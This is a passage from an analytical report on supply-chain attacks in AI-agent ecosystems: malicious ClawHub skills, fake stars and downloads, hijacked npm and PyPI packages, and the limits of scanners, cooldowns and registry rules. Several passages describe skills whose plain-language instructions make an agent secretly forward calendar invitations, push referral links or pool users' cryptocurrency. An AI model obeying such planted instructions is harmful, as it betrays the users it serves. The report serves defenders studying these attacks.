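OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) breaks down the skills by publisher, which helps explain the differences. One publisher uploaded 354 of the 386 skills. The total includes at least one skill, about Tesla cars, that OpenSourceMalware marks as not malicious, although its publisher also uploaded malware.

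Two days later, *ClawHavoc* by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's emergency response team, attributed 677 packages to the same prolific publisher and 390 to another who isn't on OpenSourceMalware's list. Together these account for most of the increase from 386 to 1,184. Antiy CERT may also have counted some skills twice. For example, a publisher who had renamed a skill has one entry in OpenSourceMalware's count but two in Antiy CERT's.

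The 1,184 malicious skills made up roughly 26% of all skills on ClawHub. The site had 3,498 skills left when Antiy CERT published its report, but it had already removed most of the malicious ones. Adding those back gives a total of about 4,620. This is a rough estimate because ClawHub may have deleted other skills too. Without the two most prolific publishers, the malicious share is about 3%.

A user's risk depended on which skills appeared in their search results, so neither percentage measures it. The prolific publisher uploaded dozens of near-identical copies of each skill, including at least 31 of one that supposedly kept other software up to date. A user looking for such a tool might have seen only these copies, even if a search for a recipe planner would have returned no malware.

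Most of these skills were online for days. The first appeared on January 27, the mass uploads began on January 31, and the project announced on February 3 that it had removed the skills it knew about. Antiy CERT found 60 still available on February 5. Unit 42 later discovered that an attacker had published two more skills on ClawHub on May 17, using the same trick with new malware and a new server.

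### Were the 7,000 downloads real?

OpenSourceMalware reports that the publisher with 354 skills had almost 7,000 downloads, and that these skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. The average was only about 20 downloads per skill. The next table divides OpenSourceMalware's minimum download figures by its minimum number of copies, so the averages are approximate.

| Subject of the skill | Copies | Downloads | Downloads per copy |
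|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub itself | 30 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Yahoo Finance | 26 | 1,000 | 38 |
| Automatic updates | 31 | 500 | 16 |
| Trends on X | 27 | 400 | 15 |
| Polymarket, a betting site | 43 | 500 | 12 |
| Finding insiders' crypto wallets | 26 | 300 | 12 |
| YouTube | 60 | 400 | 7 |

Automated downloads could easily explain the lower averages. In Tenable's tests on npm, a package with no users received more than 130 downloads per version from mirrors and scanners. ClawHub was younger and probably attracted fewer bots, but several security teams were examining its skills that week. An audit of the whole registry would add at least one download to each copy if the auditors downloaded skills the way users do.

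Deliberate inflation seems less likely. O'Reilly had just added more than 4,000 false downloads to a single ClawHub skill, and an attacker who knew the method would have had little reason to stop at seven downloads for each of 60 YouTube skills. However, the publisher may not have known about it, or may have expected ClawHub to delete any skill that attracted attention.

Bots that copy everything should download each skill about equally often, but the skills named after ClawHub stood out, averaging 100 downloads each. Some may have been online longer. New users looking for a tool to manage ClawHub may also have found a fake one, in which case many of the downloads were real. If bots downloaded each copy about a dozen times, they would account for about 4,200 of the publisher's 7,000 downloads. The other 2,800 or so could have come from people, their agents, or someone deliberately inflating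 the count.

Even a real download didn't necessarily lead to an infection, because the user or agent still had to follow the fake setup instructions. The 60 skills that Antiy CERT found still online had 14,285 downloads, an average of about 238 each, and the same doubts apply to that count. Neither report shows how many computers the malware reached.

OpenSourceMalware found that one malicious publisher had starred another's skills on ClawHub, and used this to connect the two accounts. This is one small sign of manufactured popularity, but a few stars can hardly explain thousands of downloads. Familiar names and dozens of copies in the search results better explain whatever real demand there was.

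### Packages that people already trusted

An attacker who hijacks a popular package can reach users its maintainers spent years attracting. On March 31, 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen account to publish malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for exchanging data with websites. Axios had more than 100 million weekly downloads, according to *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution*. That averages about 600,000 an hour, and the malicious versions were available for roughly three hours.

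Most people who downloaded Axios in those hours were probably safe. Many projects specify the exact version of each package they use, so they would have fetched an older, harmless release. Even if only one download in a hundred had included the malicious code, the attack would have reached about 6,000 installations an hour. By comparison, the second Stargazers campaign recorded 1,061 launches in two weeks.

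The hijacking of LiteLLM a week earlier affected AI developers more directly, because many agent frameworks depend on it. The attackers appear to have obtained the publishing password through their earlier attack on the security scanner Trivy. PyPI blocked the package within hours. Developers who installed it before then had not been careless. Its stars and downloads were genuine, so checking them would only have reassured those developers.

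A milder incident affected the coding assistant Cline in February 2026, when someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded around 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the main harm was that people got a powerful agent they hadn't asked for. Such an attack can also raise another project's installation count with real installations that nobody chose.

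Hijacking can also spread automatically. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, searched infected computers for publishing passwords and used them to add itself to other packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 affected packages. A second version followed in November, and attackers released similar worms in 2026. The infected packages already had users, so the attackers did not need fake stars to reach them.

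The malicious code in postmark-mcp came from the package's own publisher, not a hijacker. This MCP server let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, and its first 15 versions worked as advertised. In September 2025, the sixteenth added one line that secretly sent the publisher a copy of every email. The publisher had earned some trust with working software, but the case is also partly impersonation, because the package used Postmark's name and the company had nothing to do with the project.

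Koi Security, which discovered the change, reported about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that 300 organizations were affected. Koi assumed that a fifth of the downloads represented organizations actively using the server, which could be far too high. At the rates seen in Tenable's tests and in the ambar-src attack, 16 versions would collect between 1,100 and 2,100 automated downloads even if nobody used the package. It may have had real users, but we can't determine how many from its download count.

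### Reach, duration and victims

The next table lists these cases. Its numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by harm.

| Case | Why people might trust it | Reported reach | Time online | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargazers, second campaign | Fake stars and forks | 142 repositories | At least two weeks | About 1,050, based on launches |
| Solidity extension | Inflated downloads and a familiar name | 54,000 downloads | About two months | At least one, who lost $500,000 |
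| Oura server | A copied project, perhaps with fake forks | Unknown | At least two months | None reported |
| ClawHavoc | Familiar names and long documentation | Almost 7,000 downloads for one publisher | Mostly days | No count |
| postmark-mcp | Working software and a company's name | 1,500 downloads a week | About a week after the change | An estimate of 300 organizations |
| Cline | A genuine reputation | About 4,000 downloads | Eight hours | No count |
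| LiteLLM | A genuine reputation | Tens of millions of monthly downloads | Hours | No complete count |
| Axios | A genuine reputation | More than 100 million weekly downloads | About three hours | No complete count |

The reach figures for Axios and LiteLLM count the packages' normal traffic, most of which never touched the malicious versions. The attackers probably faked much of the figure for the Solidity extension. Terefos could count launches because the attackers left their statistics page open, and Kaspersky learned of its victim from a request for help. If a campaign has no known victims, there may have been none, or the attackers may have kept their records private.

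The harm per victim varies just as much. One Solidity developer lost half a million dollars, while many people affected by the Cline incident only had to uninstall a program. A password stolen from a company's build server may give the attacker access to thousands of other people's data, so counting that server as one victim could understate the harm.

A fair comparison would need the number of computers that ran each malicious program and an estimate of what each owner lost. Investigators can sometimes count the computers by taking over an attacker's server and recording which machines contact it. They would also have to exclude test machines, which make up a larger share in a small campaign than in a large one.

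### Are fake stars the wrong thing to worry about?

These cases support a serious objection to the concern about fake stars, because the attacks with the widest reach used genuinely popular packages. Removing every fake star from GitHub wouldn't have protected any Axios or LiteLLM users. A company with limited time might therefore do better to control how it installs updates than to investigate whether new tools are really popular.

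The usual reply is that most attackers can't hijack a famous package because they would first have to steal a maintainer's password or break into a build system, whereas anyone can publish a new project and make it look used. Faking popularity is also cheap, which supports this argument. At the Stargazers rate, 100 stars cost $10, and O'Reilly and Silverfort reached the top of ClawHub's rankings without paying anything. Stafford (2026), in *Someone Cloned an Oura Ring MCP Server and Poisoned the Supply Chain*, says such an attack takes "five accounts and some patience".

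Stafford, who is building a system for verifying agent tools, relies on Straiker's report for the five accounts, so the Oura case is a poor basis for that estimate. Even without that case, faking popularity is cheap and doesn't require stolen passwords.

Impersonation is even cheaper than faking popularity. ClawHavoc's publishers seem to have managed without inflated counts, and two AI assistants recommended a malicious Walmart tool that had only five stars. An attacker who lost access to fake stars could still copy names and readme files. Faked popularity helps attackers only to the extent that it attracts victims whom a good imitation alone would have missed, and no investigator has measured how many there are.

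FakeGit might provide a first estimate. Island has download counts for about 200 of the malicious repositories, and could check whether, among those imitating equally popular tools, the ones with more stars had more downloads. The result would be uncertain, since bots probably made some of the downloads and the attackers may have bought stars for their most promising fakes. Still, we would learn more from it than from another count of malicious repositories.

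These attacks are also more connected than the objection implies. Malware from a fake repository often steals developers' passwords, which attackers can use to take over genuine accounts. Terefos found signs of this in the Stargazers network. One of its repositories had been harmless since 2021, and other users had forked it 25 times. In June 2024, somebody using the owner's account replaced its readme with a link to malware, and Terefos believes the account had been stolen. The attacker apparently chose that repository because it was the owner's most popular. Nobody has traced a hijacking on the scale of Axios or LiteLLM back to a repository with fake stars, but a developer who installs a tool with 100 fake stars may also hold the publishing password for a package that thousands of people use.

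## How well do scanners and waiting periods stop malicious tools?

After the first attacks on ClawHub in early 2026, the registry began checking skills with VirusTotal and with ClawScan, its own automated reviewer. Unit 42 examined the registry from February to May and still found five malicious skills that anyone could download. Two were the skills published in May that reused ClawHavoc's fake setup step. ClawHub's audit had passed one and had no verdict on the other. A third was built to evade detection, and VirusTotal marked it clean.

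Another two made money through the agent itself. One posed as a financial adviser and instructed the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's website and always recommend the publisher's referral links. The other had agents pool their cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before a new coin launched. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many the scanners had blocked, so we can't calculate the scanners' failure rate.

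### What each check looks at

VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware. It scans a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. Static analysis searches the code and text, without running anything, for suspicious patterns such as a command that downloads and runs a program. A language model can assess whether the instructions and scripts together fit the skill's stated purpose. The check that takes the most resources is to run the skill in a sandbox and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which computers it contacts.

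VirusTotal and static rules struggle to catch malicious instructions written in plain language. The calendar skill that tells the agent to send a copy of every invitation to an outside address "for backup" has no scripts, so VirusTotal has no malicious file to recognize. A static rule could search for "send a copy", but it would miss the same request in other words and flag legitimate backup tools. The instruction is malicious because the user never wanted the copies to go to that address.

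In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Cisco's skill scanner on 93 malicious skills from a collection whose attacks are written in ordinary language. The scanner caught 7.5% of them using fixed rules alone and 96.8% when a language model was added.

Reviewers based on language models can detect harmful content and still let it through, and their verdicts can change from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues also tested skill-vetter, a set of instructions that makes a coding agent act as a reviewer. In 151 of the 177 cases where it let a malicious skill through, the review had identified the harmful part but rated it not serious enough to block. When the researchers ran Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard three times on 129 skills from public registries, its verdict changed between runs for 64% of them, so a skill that fails one day could pass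 the next. These were hard cases, since other researchers had labeled all 129 malicious and Yang and colleagues judged 34 of them harmless.

Running a skill provides evidence that reading it can't. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gave the same language model different kinds of evidence about 140 skills. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The model scored 0.70 from the skill's contents alone, 0.85 with a record of a sandbox run added, and 0.89 with static analysis as well. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Because the test included only 60 harmless skills, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. A sandbox run that shows nothing harmful doesn't prove that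 a skill is safe, because the agent chooses which steps to try and may never reach the harmful one.

### False alarms among 10,000 skills

A scanner's recall is the share of malicious skills that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags. Even with high recall and a low false-positive rate, most of its alerts can be wrong, because harmless skills are so much more common than malicious ones.

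Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 1%, or 100, are malicious. A scanner with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless skills. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, are correct. In general, if p is the malicious share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

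The 1% in this example is realistic. *ClawdPwned* classified 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as likely malicious, and at that rate about 26% of the alerts would be correct. A pass is more informative than an alert. In the example, only 10 of the 9,415 skills that pass are malicious, so a pass lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%.

The next table repeats the calculation with measured rates. Most come from *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 scanner setups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The last two rows come from Yang and colleagues, who used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The alert columns are approximate and assume that 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious.

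| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 98 | 2,320 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 93 | 3,630 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 87 | 1,530 |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 36 | 950 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 29 | 200 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 22 | 10 |
| skill-vetter, with the Qwen3.6 model | 93.0% | 6.3% | 93 | 620 |
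| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% | 7 | 0 |

Skill-vetter has the best balance between recall and false positives in the table, but no registry in Yang and colleagues' survey used it. Its results depend heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-5.4 in place of Qwen3.6, its recall rose slightly to 94.6%, but its false-positive rate rose much more, to 30.8%.

Many false alarms come from treating powerful actions as suspicious. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent a secret key to an outside service. That service had issued the key, and the skill was using it to log in.

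VirusTotal's measured false-positive rate is probably too low. Guo and colleagues drew their harmless skills from the most downloaded on ClawHub and treated them as safe partly because they had passed the registry's screening, which included VirusTotal. Skills that VirusTotal had already flagged were therefore less likely to be in the sample. Choosing by downloads could also have let in planted skills, since researchers had reached the top of the registry with faked downloads, but a few among 4,000 would hardly change the rates.

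VirusTotal's recall depends even more on the sample. It rose from 21.6% to 87.9% on the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from actual attacks. Two accounts published 81% of these skills, and most delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognizing. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole passwords or keys directly. The researchers started their collection from published reports of attacks, so antivirus companies had had time to learn about the malware. The 87.9% therefore doesn't measure how many of these skills VirusTotal would have caught on the day they appeared.

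Scanners do worse on attacks from unfamiliar sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested them on collections not used to develop its own detector. Run without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught none. The benchmark's own detector, which learned from word patterns, caught 95.6% but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless skills.

The results for MCP servers are no better. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Cisco's MCP scanner caught 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server and flagged 16.3% of the harmless ones. Flagging one session in six at random would have done about as well. The scanner reads only a server's advertised list of tools, so it can't detect changes in the code behind them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which looked for security flaws rather than deliberate malice, traced false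 alarms from a Cisco tool to a similar cause. The Cisco tool used a language model to judge servers' tools by their descriptions, and it flagged some for having legitimate but powerful functions.

### When scanners disagree

A registry can run several scanners, but they often disagree about which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. About 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

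Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 7%. But SkillSpector warned about 75% of the skills that ClawHub called suspicious, often because they requested broad access or didn't fully describe what they did. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, conclude that a registry needs several kinds of check. Their data support this, although the final verdicts came from a language model, not people.

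*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for sending voice messages that passes an access token to a script. Snyk rated this a serious risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed it with a warning about something else, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token. A user who saw all four reports would still have to decide whether handling a token this way was acceptable.

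In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) checked the scanners' accuracy by having two people label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They flagged anything that deserved a closer look, including privacy problems, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of apparently clean skills are malware. The sample also came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March.

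In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, false alarms. They took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had both raised an alert and used a language model to compare each skill with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers then checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and found all of them harmless. This method reduces false alarms, but it would probably clear some of FakeGit's copies, because an impersonator who copies an entire project also copies the context that makes a skill look legitimate.

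### Waiting a few days

Under a waiting period, the package manager ignores any version that is too new, without having to judge the software itself. With a four-day rule, a developer who installs a package on Wednesday gets last month's version even if a new one came out on Monday. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv among the package managers that introduced such rules in 2025 and 2026.

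Waiting periods differ in length and strictness. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it will still install a newer release if no older one fits the request. If the user explicitly sets a waiting period, recent versions of pnpm refuse newer releases even when no older one fits. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, now waits at least three days, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

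Tenable recommends waiting three to four days, because security companies and volunteers usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. The best evidence for this is in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish harmful versions of genuine packages. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs reports that the malicious versions of Axios were discovered after about three hours, and that those in another npm attack, s1ngularity, were online for about four hours.

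The sample includes only attacks that somebody discovered and reported, so it can't yet include a recent attack that will stay hidden for a year. The packages also had many users, and security companies watched them closely. An unknown tool with faked popularity can stay online much longer. The fake Solidity extension was online for about two months, so a four-day wait wouldn't have protected the developer who lost $500,000. Waiting therefore works much better against hijacked packages than against manufactured popularity.

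The waiting period also has to restart with every version. The attacker behind ambar-src added malware three days after publishing the first harmless versions. If the waiting period had started at the package's first release, it would have been almost over when the malicious version appeared.

### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait rely on others to install the bad version first. Paterson argues that if everyone waited four days, the malware would go unnoticed for that time and then reach everyone at once. LWN, a news site about open source software, reports that Paterson would rather separate publishing a release from distributing it.

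In a forum thread of the same name, opened by carlana, a commenter who had written an early post in favor of waiting replied that people who wait rely on security companies, not on other developers. These companies earn money by finding malware quickly, and they examine new packages whether or not anyone installs them. Tenable's experiments support this, since scanners and other bots downloaded its test packages even though nobody used them.

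The reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognize in a package's code. It is weaker for a skill whose only harmful part is a sentence of instructions, since many scanners miss those. It also doesn't hold for the Solidity case, where Kaspersky investigated because a victim asked for help. If nobody had installed that extension, its malware might have stayed undiscovered longer. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to delay their malware's activity until the waiting period ends. This would defeat a check that only runs the package briefly, although a scanner that examines the code might still find the malware.

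Waiting also delays fixes. If a release patches a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a four-day rule leaves the user exposed for four more days. Dependabot's default wait therefore doesn't apply to security updates. A team that uses a strict rule needs a similar exception, and somebody has to decide which releases qualify.

### Fake stars as a warning sign

Socket built a fake-star alert from StarScout's results, and it appeared for only 283 of about two million lists of software components, or roughly one in 7,000. Alerts this rare take little time to investigate, but they can't be the main defence against malicious packages.

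The alert is rare partly because StarScout linked fake stars to only 738 packages. Most of the suspected campaigns promoted GitHub repositories that offered a direct download, and a list of a company's packages wouldn't include those. Socket's figure doesn't show how many of the 283 lists contained malware, so we can't calculate the alert's recall or false-positive rate.

A fake-star alert on an established package is more likely to indicate self-promotion than an attack, since He et al. classified fewer than 10% of the surviving repositories with packages as spam or phishing. An alert is more worrying for an unknown repository that offers a program to download, because 90% of the repositories in suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub. The absence of an alert doesn't show that either kind of project is safe. The malicious Walmart tool had five stars, and the stars of Axios and LiteLLM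 were genuine.

### Catalogues, fixed versions and trial runs

A company can also limit its developers to a curated catalogue, pin each package to an exact version, or try new tools on an isolated machine. Nobody has tested these defences against the attacks in this table, so its entries are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Attack | Four-day wait | Pinned version | Curated catalogue | Isolated trial |
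|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and LiteLLM | Yes | Yes, for existing users | Only if it reviews each update | Only if repeated for each update |
| postmark-mcp | Partly, since the change was online for about a week | Yes, for existing users | Only if it reviews each update | Only if someone checks who receives a test email |
| ClawHavoc | Mostly | No | Yes, if a reviewer questions the setup step | Yes, if the trial follows the setup step |
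| Solidity extension | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| FakeGit | Unclear | No | Yes, if a reviewer checks the publisher | Yes, if the trial runs the downloaded program |

Pinning protects people who already have a good version, but not those whose first installation is malicious, which is the usual danger with faked popularity and impersonation. Pinning to a version number can also fail if attackers replace the files under that number. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes this happening in the attack on Trivy, where the attackers overwrote existing versions instead of publishing a new one. A waiting period based on the original release date might not have helped either. Pinning to a cryptographic fingerprint of the files is safer because any change to the files produces a different fingerprint.

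A catalogue is useful only if someone reviews what goes into it, as FakeGit's many listings in public catalogues show. It also matters whether the catalogue keeps its own copy of each tool. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two registries that linked to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. An attacker could have registered the old account names and replaced the skills, including one with 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this.

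Even a stored copy of a skill can change its behavior if it depends on outside content. The skill that posed as a financial adviser fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change them without touching the approved files. Pinning the skill wouldn't have prevented this, so a reviewer would have had to object to the use of outside content before approving it.

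An isolated trial is most useful when it looks like ordinary use. For the email assistant, a developer could create a mailbox with invented messages and a calendar with fake appointments, then check where the agent sends this data. Tenable also recommends running software builds on temporary machines with limited internet access and destroying the machines after each job. This limits the damage from undetected malware. An assistant in daily use is harder to isolate because it needs the real mailbox and an internet connection.

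## Which platform rules and laws have worked?

Pinning and trial runs protect only the developers who use them, but a platform can remove a malicious tool for everyone. Removals that follow a specific report have the best evidence of success. No platform appears to have published figures on manufactured popularity from before and after a rule change, so the evidence comes mostly from outsiders who bought stars, reported malware or checked what was still online.

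### GitHub's ban on fake stars

GitHub's acceptable use policy forbids fake interactions, rank abuse and activity in exchange for rewards. These rules didn't prevent the surge in fake star campaigns in 2024, though it might have been larger without them.

Test purchases suggest that GitHub catches many throwaway accounts but few established ones. Most of the stars bought by WIRED and by Shen and colleagues later disappeared, while Marlow's expensive stars outlasted the cheap ones. A buyer may therefore avoid most enforcement of the ban by paying around a euro per star.

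Repositories are also removed more often than the accounts that promote them. By January 2025, about 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns had disappeared, but about 43% of the accounts, or roughly 129,000, remained. More than half the accounts had gone, and some of the rest may belong to real people, so ai.rud.is (2026) overstates the problem when it concludes that the sellers' workforce survives each wave of enforcement "largely intact". Still, the surviving accounts can star other projects, and attackers can replace deleted repositories within hours, as the game-cheat network did.

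Hao He and colleagues suspect that GitHub removes fake accounts and malware without using one to find the other. They found several malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online. They suggest that GitHub use fake stars to decide which repositories to check for malware.

GitHub seems to act when someone reports a problem. The research team reported 130 phishing repositories that were still online, and all 130 were gone by August 2025. The team also reported two accounts that existed almost entirely to spam search engines, one with 213 repositories and the other with 139. One account disappeared, and the other had only 17 public repositories left. Some owners may have deleted their own work, but ordinary repositories disappear far less often. The results are encouraging for malware but are weaker evidence about fake stars, because the team didn't report most of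 the other suspected projects, for fear of accusing innocent people.

GitHub doesn't appear to have changed how it counts stars or ranks trending projects in 2026. Its main change was to hide the lists of people who starred a repository, although He and colleagues write that they couldn't have done their study without GitHub's openness.

### ClawHub's rules for publishers

ClawHub's minimum account age targets people who open a GitHub account and immediately upload malware. When the minimum was one week, an attacker could wait or buy a used account for about $2. One publisher uploaded 354 malicious skills, so a $2 account would have cost less than a cent per skill. A daily upload limit for each new publisher would have been a bigger obstacle. Nobody appears to have compared malicious uploads before and after the age rule.

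Banning publishers can be very effective when a few of them upload most of the malware, as they did on ClawHub. By contrast, FakeGit used almost as many GitHub accounts as repositories, so banning an account would typically have removed only one repository.

Banning an account doesn't stop the person behind it from returning. OpenClaw banned the publishers of the five skills that Unit 42 reported. But Unit 42 also found new skills using a server from the first attacks, which was still active more than three months after researchers had exposed it. ClawHub can't shut down a server it doesn't control, but it can block skills that mention the server's address.

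### Did screening clean up ClawHub?

ClawHub added VirusTotal scanning in February 2026, and attackers found a way around it within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two publishers that contained no malware themselves. Each included instructions to install a required program from a polished website that imitated OpenClaw's, and the website supplied the malware.

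The website went offline by February 9, after OpenSourceMalware worked with its hosting company. This removed the malicious download for all 40 skills at once, including copies of the skills that people had already installed.

OpenSourceMalware seems too pessimistic in arguing that ClawHub can't do much once attackers move their malware elsewhere. The 37 skills from the main publisher all sent users to the same address, so ClawHub could have searched for that address as soon as someone reported the first skill. It could also have held any skill that required a program from an unfamiliar website for review. The two skills that Unit 42 found in May still used this kind of fake requirement, three months after it had become the best-known trick on the registry.

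ClawHub failed even more clearly with another of Unit 42's five skills. Users could still download it in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly identified it as malicious in March. ClawHub could have removed it by acting on that report, without a better scanner.

The share of malicious skills seems to have fallen. Koi Security's audit on February 1 found that 12% were malicious, whereas in the later study by Koc and colleagues, ClawHub had judged only 0.3% malicious. But the lower figure excludes any malicious skills that ClawHub's screening missed. Two publishers were also responsible for most of the early malware, so removing their skills would have sharply reduced the share even without any scanning. A fair comparison would apply the same test to random samples of skills from before and after February.

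In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills, and it now runs NVIDIA's analysis tool on all of them. No before-and-after figures appear to exist for this either. Judging by its results in the study by Koc and colleagues, the tool may be more useful for warning users about broad access than for catching malware.

OpenSourceMalware reported in February that malicious skills deleted from the ClawHub registry were still in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository, which acts as a backup of the registry. Many people copied that repository for their own use, so they received the malware too. OpenSourceMalware had raised the problem with OpenClaw several times. OpenClaw may have cleaned up the repository since then.

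### Why ClawHub's download counter failed twice

After O'Reilly's demonstration in January, ClawHub limited repeated requests on the ordinary download route. Silverfort could still inflate a skill's download count in March because the limits didn't cover a separate function that updated the counter.

It was easy to leave that function open to the public because ClawHub's developers used Convex, which lets outsiders call any function labeled public. This one should have been labeled "internal". Silverfort adds that AI wrote almost all of ClawHub's code and argues that such code needs human review. But a reviewer who looked only at the download route could have missed the problem. It would have been safer to list every function that could change the counter and check who was allowed to call each one.

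Silverfort reported the flaw on March 16, and OpenClaw fixed it in under 24 hours. This is the clearest success among ClawHub's policies, because it closed a known way to fake downloads. The fix may not have corrected counts that others had already inflated. To correct those, ClawHub would have to compare each skill's total with its records of actual download requests and remove the excess.

### What npm and PyPI can block

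npm and PyPI have put most of their effort into preventing attackers from hijacking packages. PyPI has required two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, since the start of 2024. Both registries also let a build system publish with a credential that expires soon after use, so that developers don't need to store a permanent one.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
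|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | An attacker who has only a stolen password | Publishing tokens that skip the second step |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential days later | An attacker who controls the build system |
| Provenance attestation | A package that someone built elsewhere, if the user checks | Malicious code from the genuine build system |
| Mass token revocation | Further use of tokens that attackers already have | Theft of new tokens from infected computers |
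| Quarantine | Installations after someone discovers the attack | Installations before the discovery |

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a package. Suppose a thief steals a publishing token for a calendar package, adds malware on a laptop and uploads the result. The thief can't produce a valid record from the project's usual build system, so a program that requires one will reject the upload. But if the thief gets the build system to add the malware, the build system will produce a genuine record for a malicious package.

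In May 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP hijacked packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the malicious packages had valid attestations that met Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for secure builds. The attestations correctly identified the build system but were not evidence that the code was safe.

The next wave of attacks included 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages. npm's pages for 42 of the packages displayed forged verification badges. A program that checked the signatures could still have exposed the forgeries, but a developer who only looked for the badge would have been misled.

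Hartman also reports that GitHub, which owns npm, cancelled about 61,274 npm tokens during the cleanup. All of them could publish packages without two-factor login, so two-factor login had left a large gap. Cancelling stolen tokens helps more when it happens quickly. The attackers collected credentials in the TanStack attack on May 11 and used one on May 18 to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code. Cancelling that credential between those dates would have prevented that release. Nobody appears to have measured whether the mass cancellation reduced later attacks.

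Fast removal has clearer benefits. In May, PyPI withdrew three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month, within hours, as it had with LiteLLM. Durabletask averages roughly 580 downloads an hour, so removing malicious versions even an hour sooner could protect many computers.

The malicious version of Nx Console was available on the Visual Studio Marketplace for only about 18 minutes, but that was long enough for a GitHub employee's editor to install it automatically. The attackers went on to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The extension had about 2.2 million installs and a verified publisher badge. The badge and the project's reputation were both genuine, so more accurate popularity counts wouldn't have helped.

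None of these measures makes download counts a more reliable sign of use. The attacker behind ambar-src could have used two-factor login and attached a valid attestation to all 724 versions, and bots would still have downloaded them. Login checks and attestations can show who published a package and how, but not whether anyone uses it.

### Verified names in MCP catalogues

The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, ties a server's name to its publisher. A publisher has to log in as a GitHub user to publish under that user's name, and has to prove control of a company's web domain to use it. This is meant to prevent impersonation and has no effect on fake stars.

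Such a rule would have kept the publisher of postmark-mcp from listing it under Postmark's own domain. That could have helped users, but only those who looked at the full name and knew which domain to expect. An attacker can also verify a lookalike account, so a login check wouldn't have stopped FakeGit's imitation of a real developer's name.

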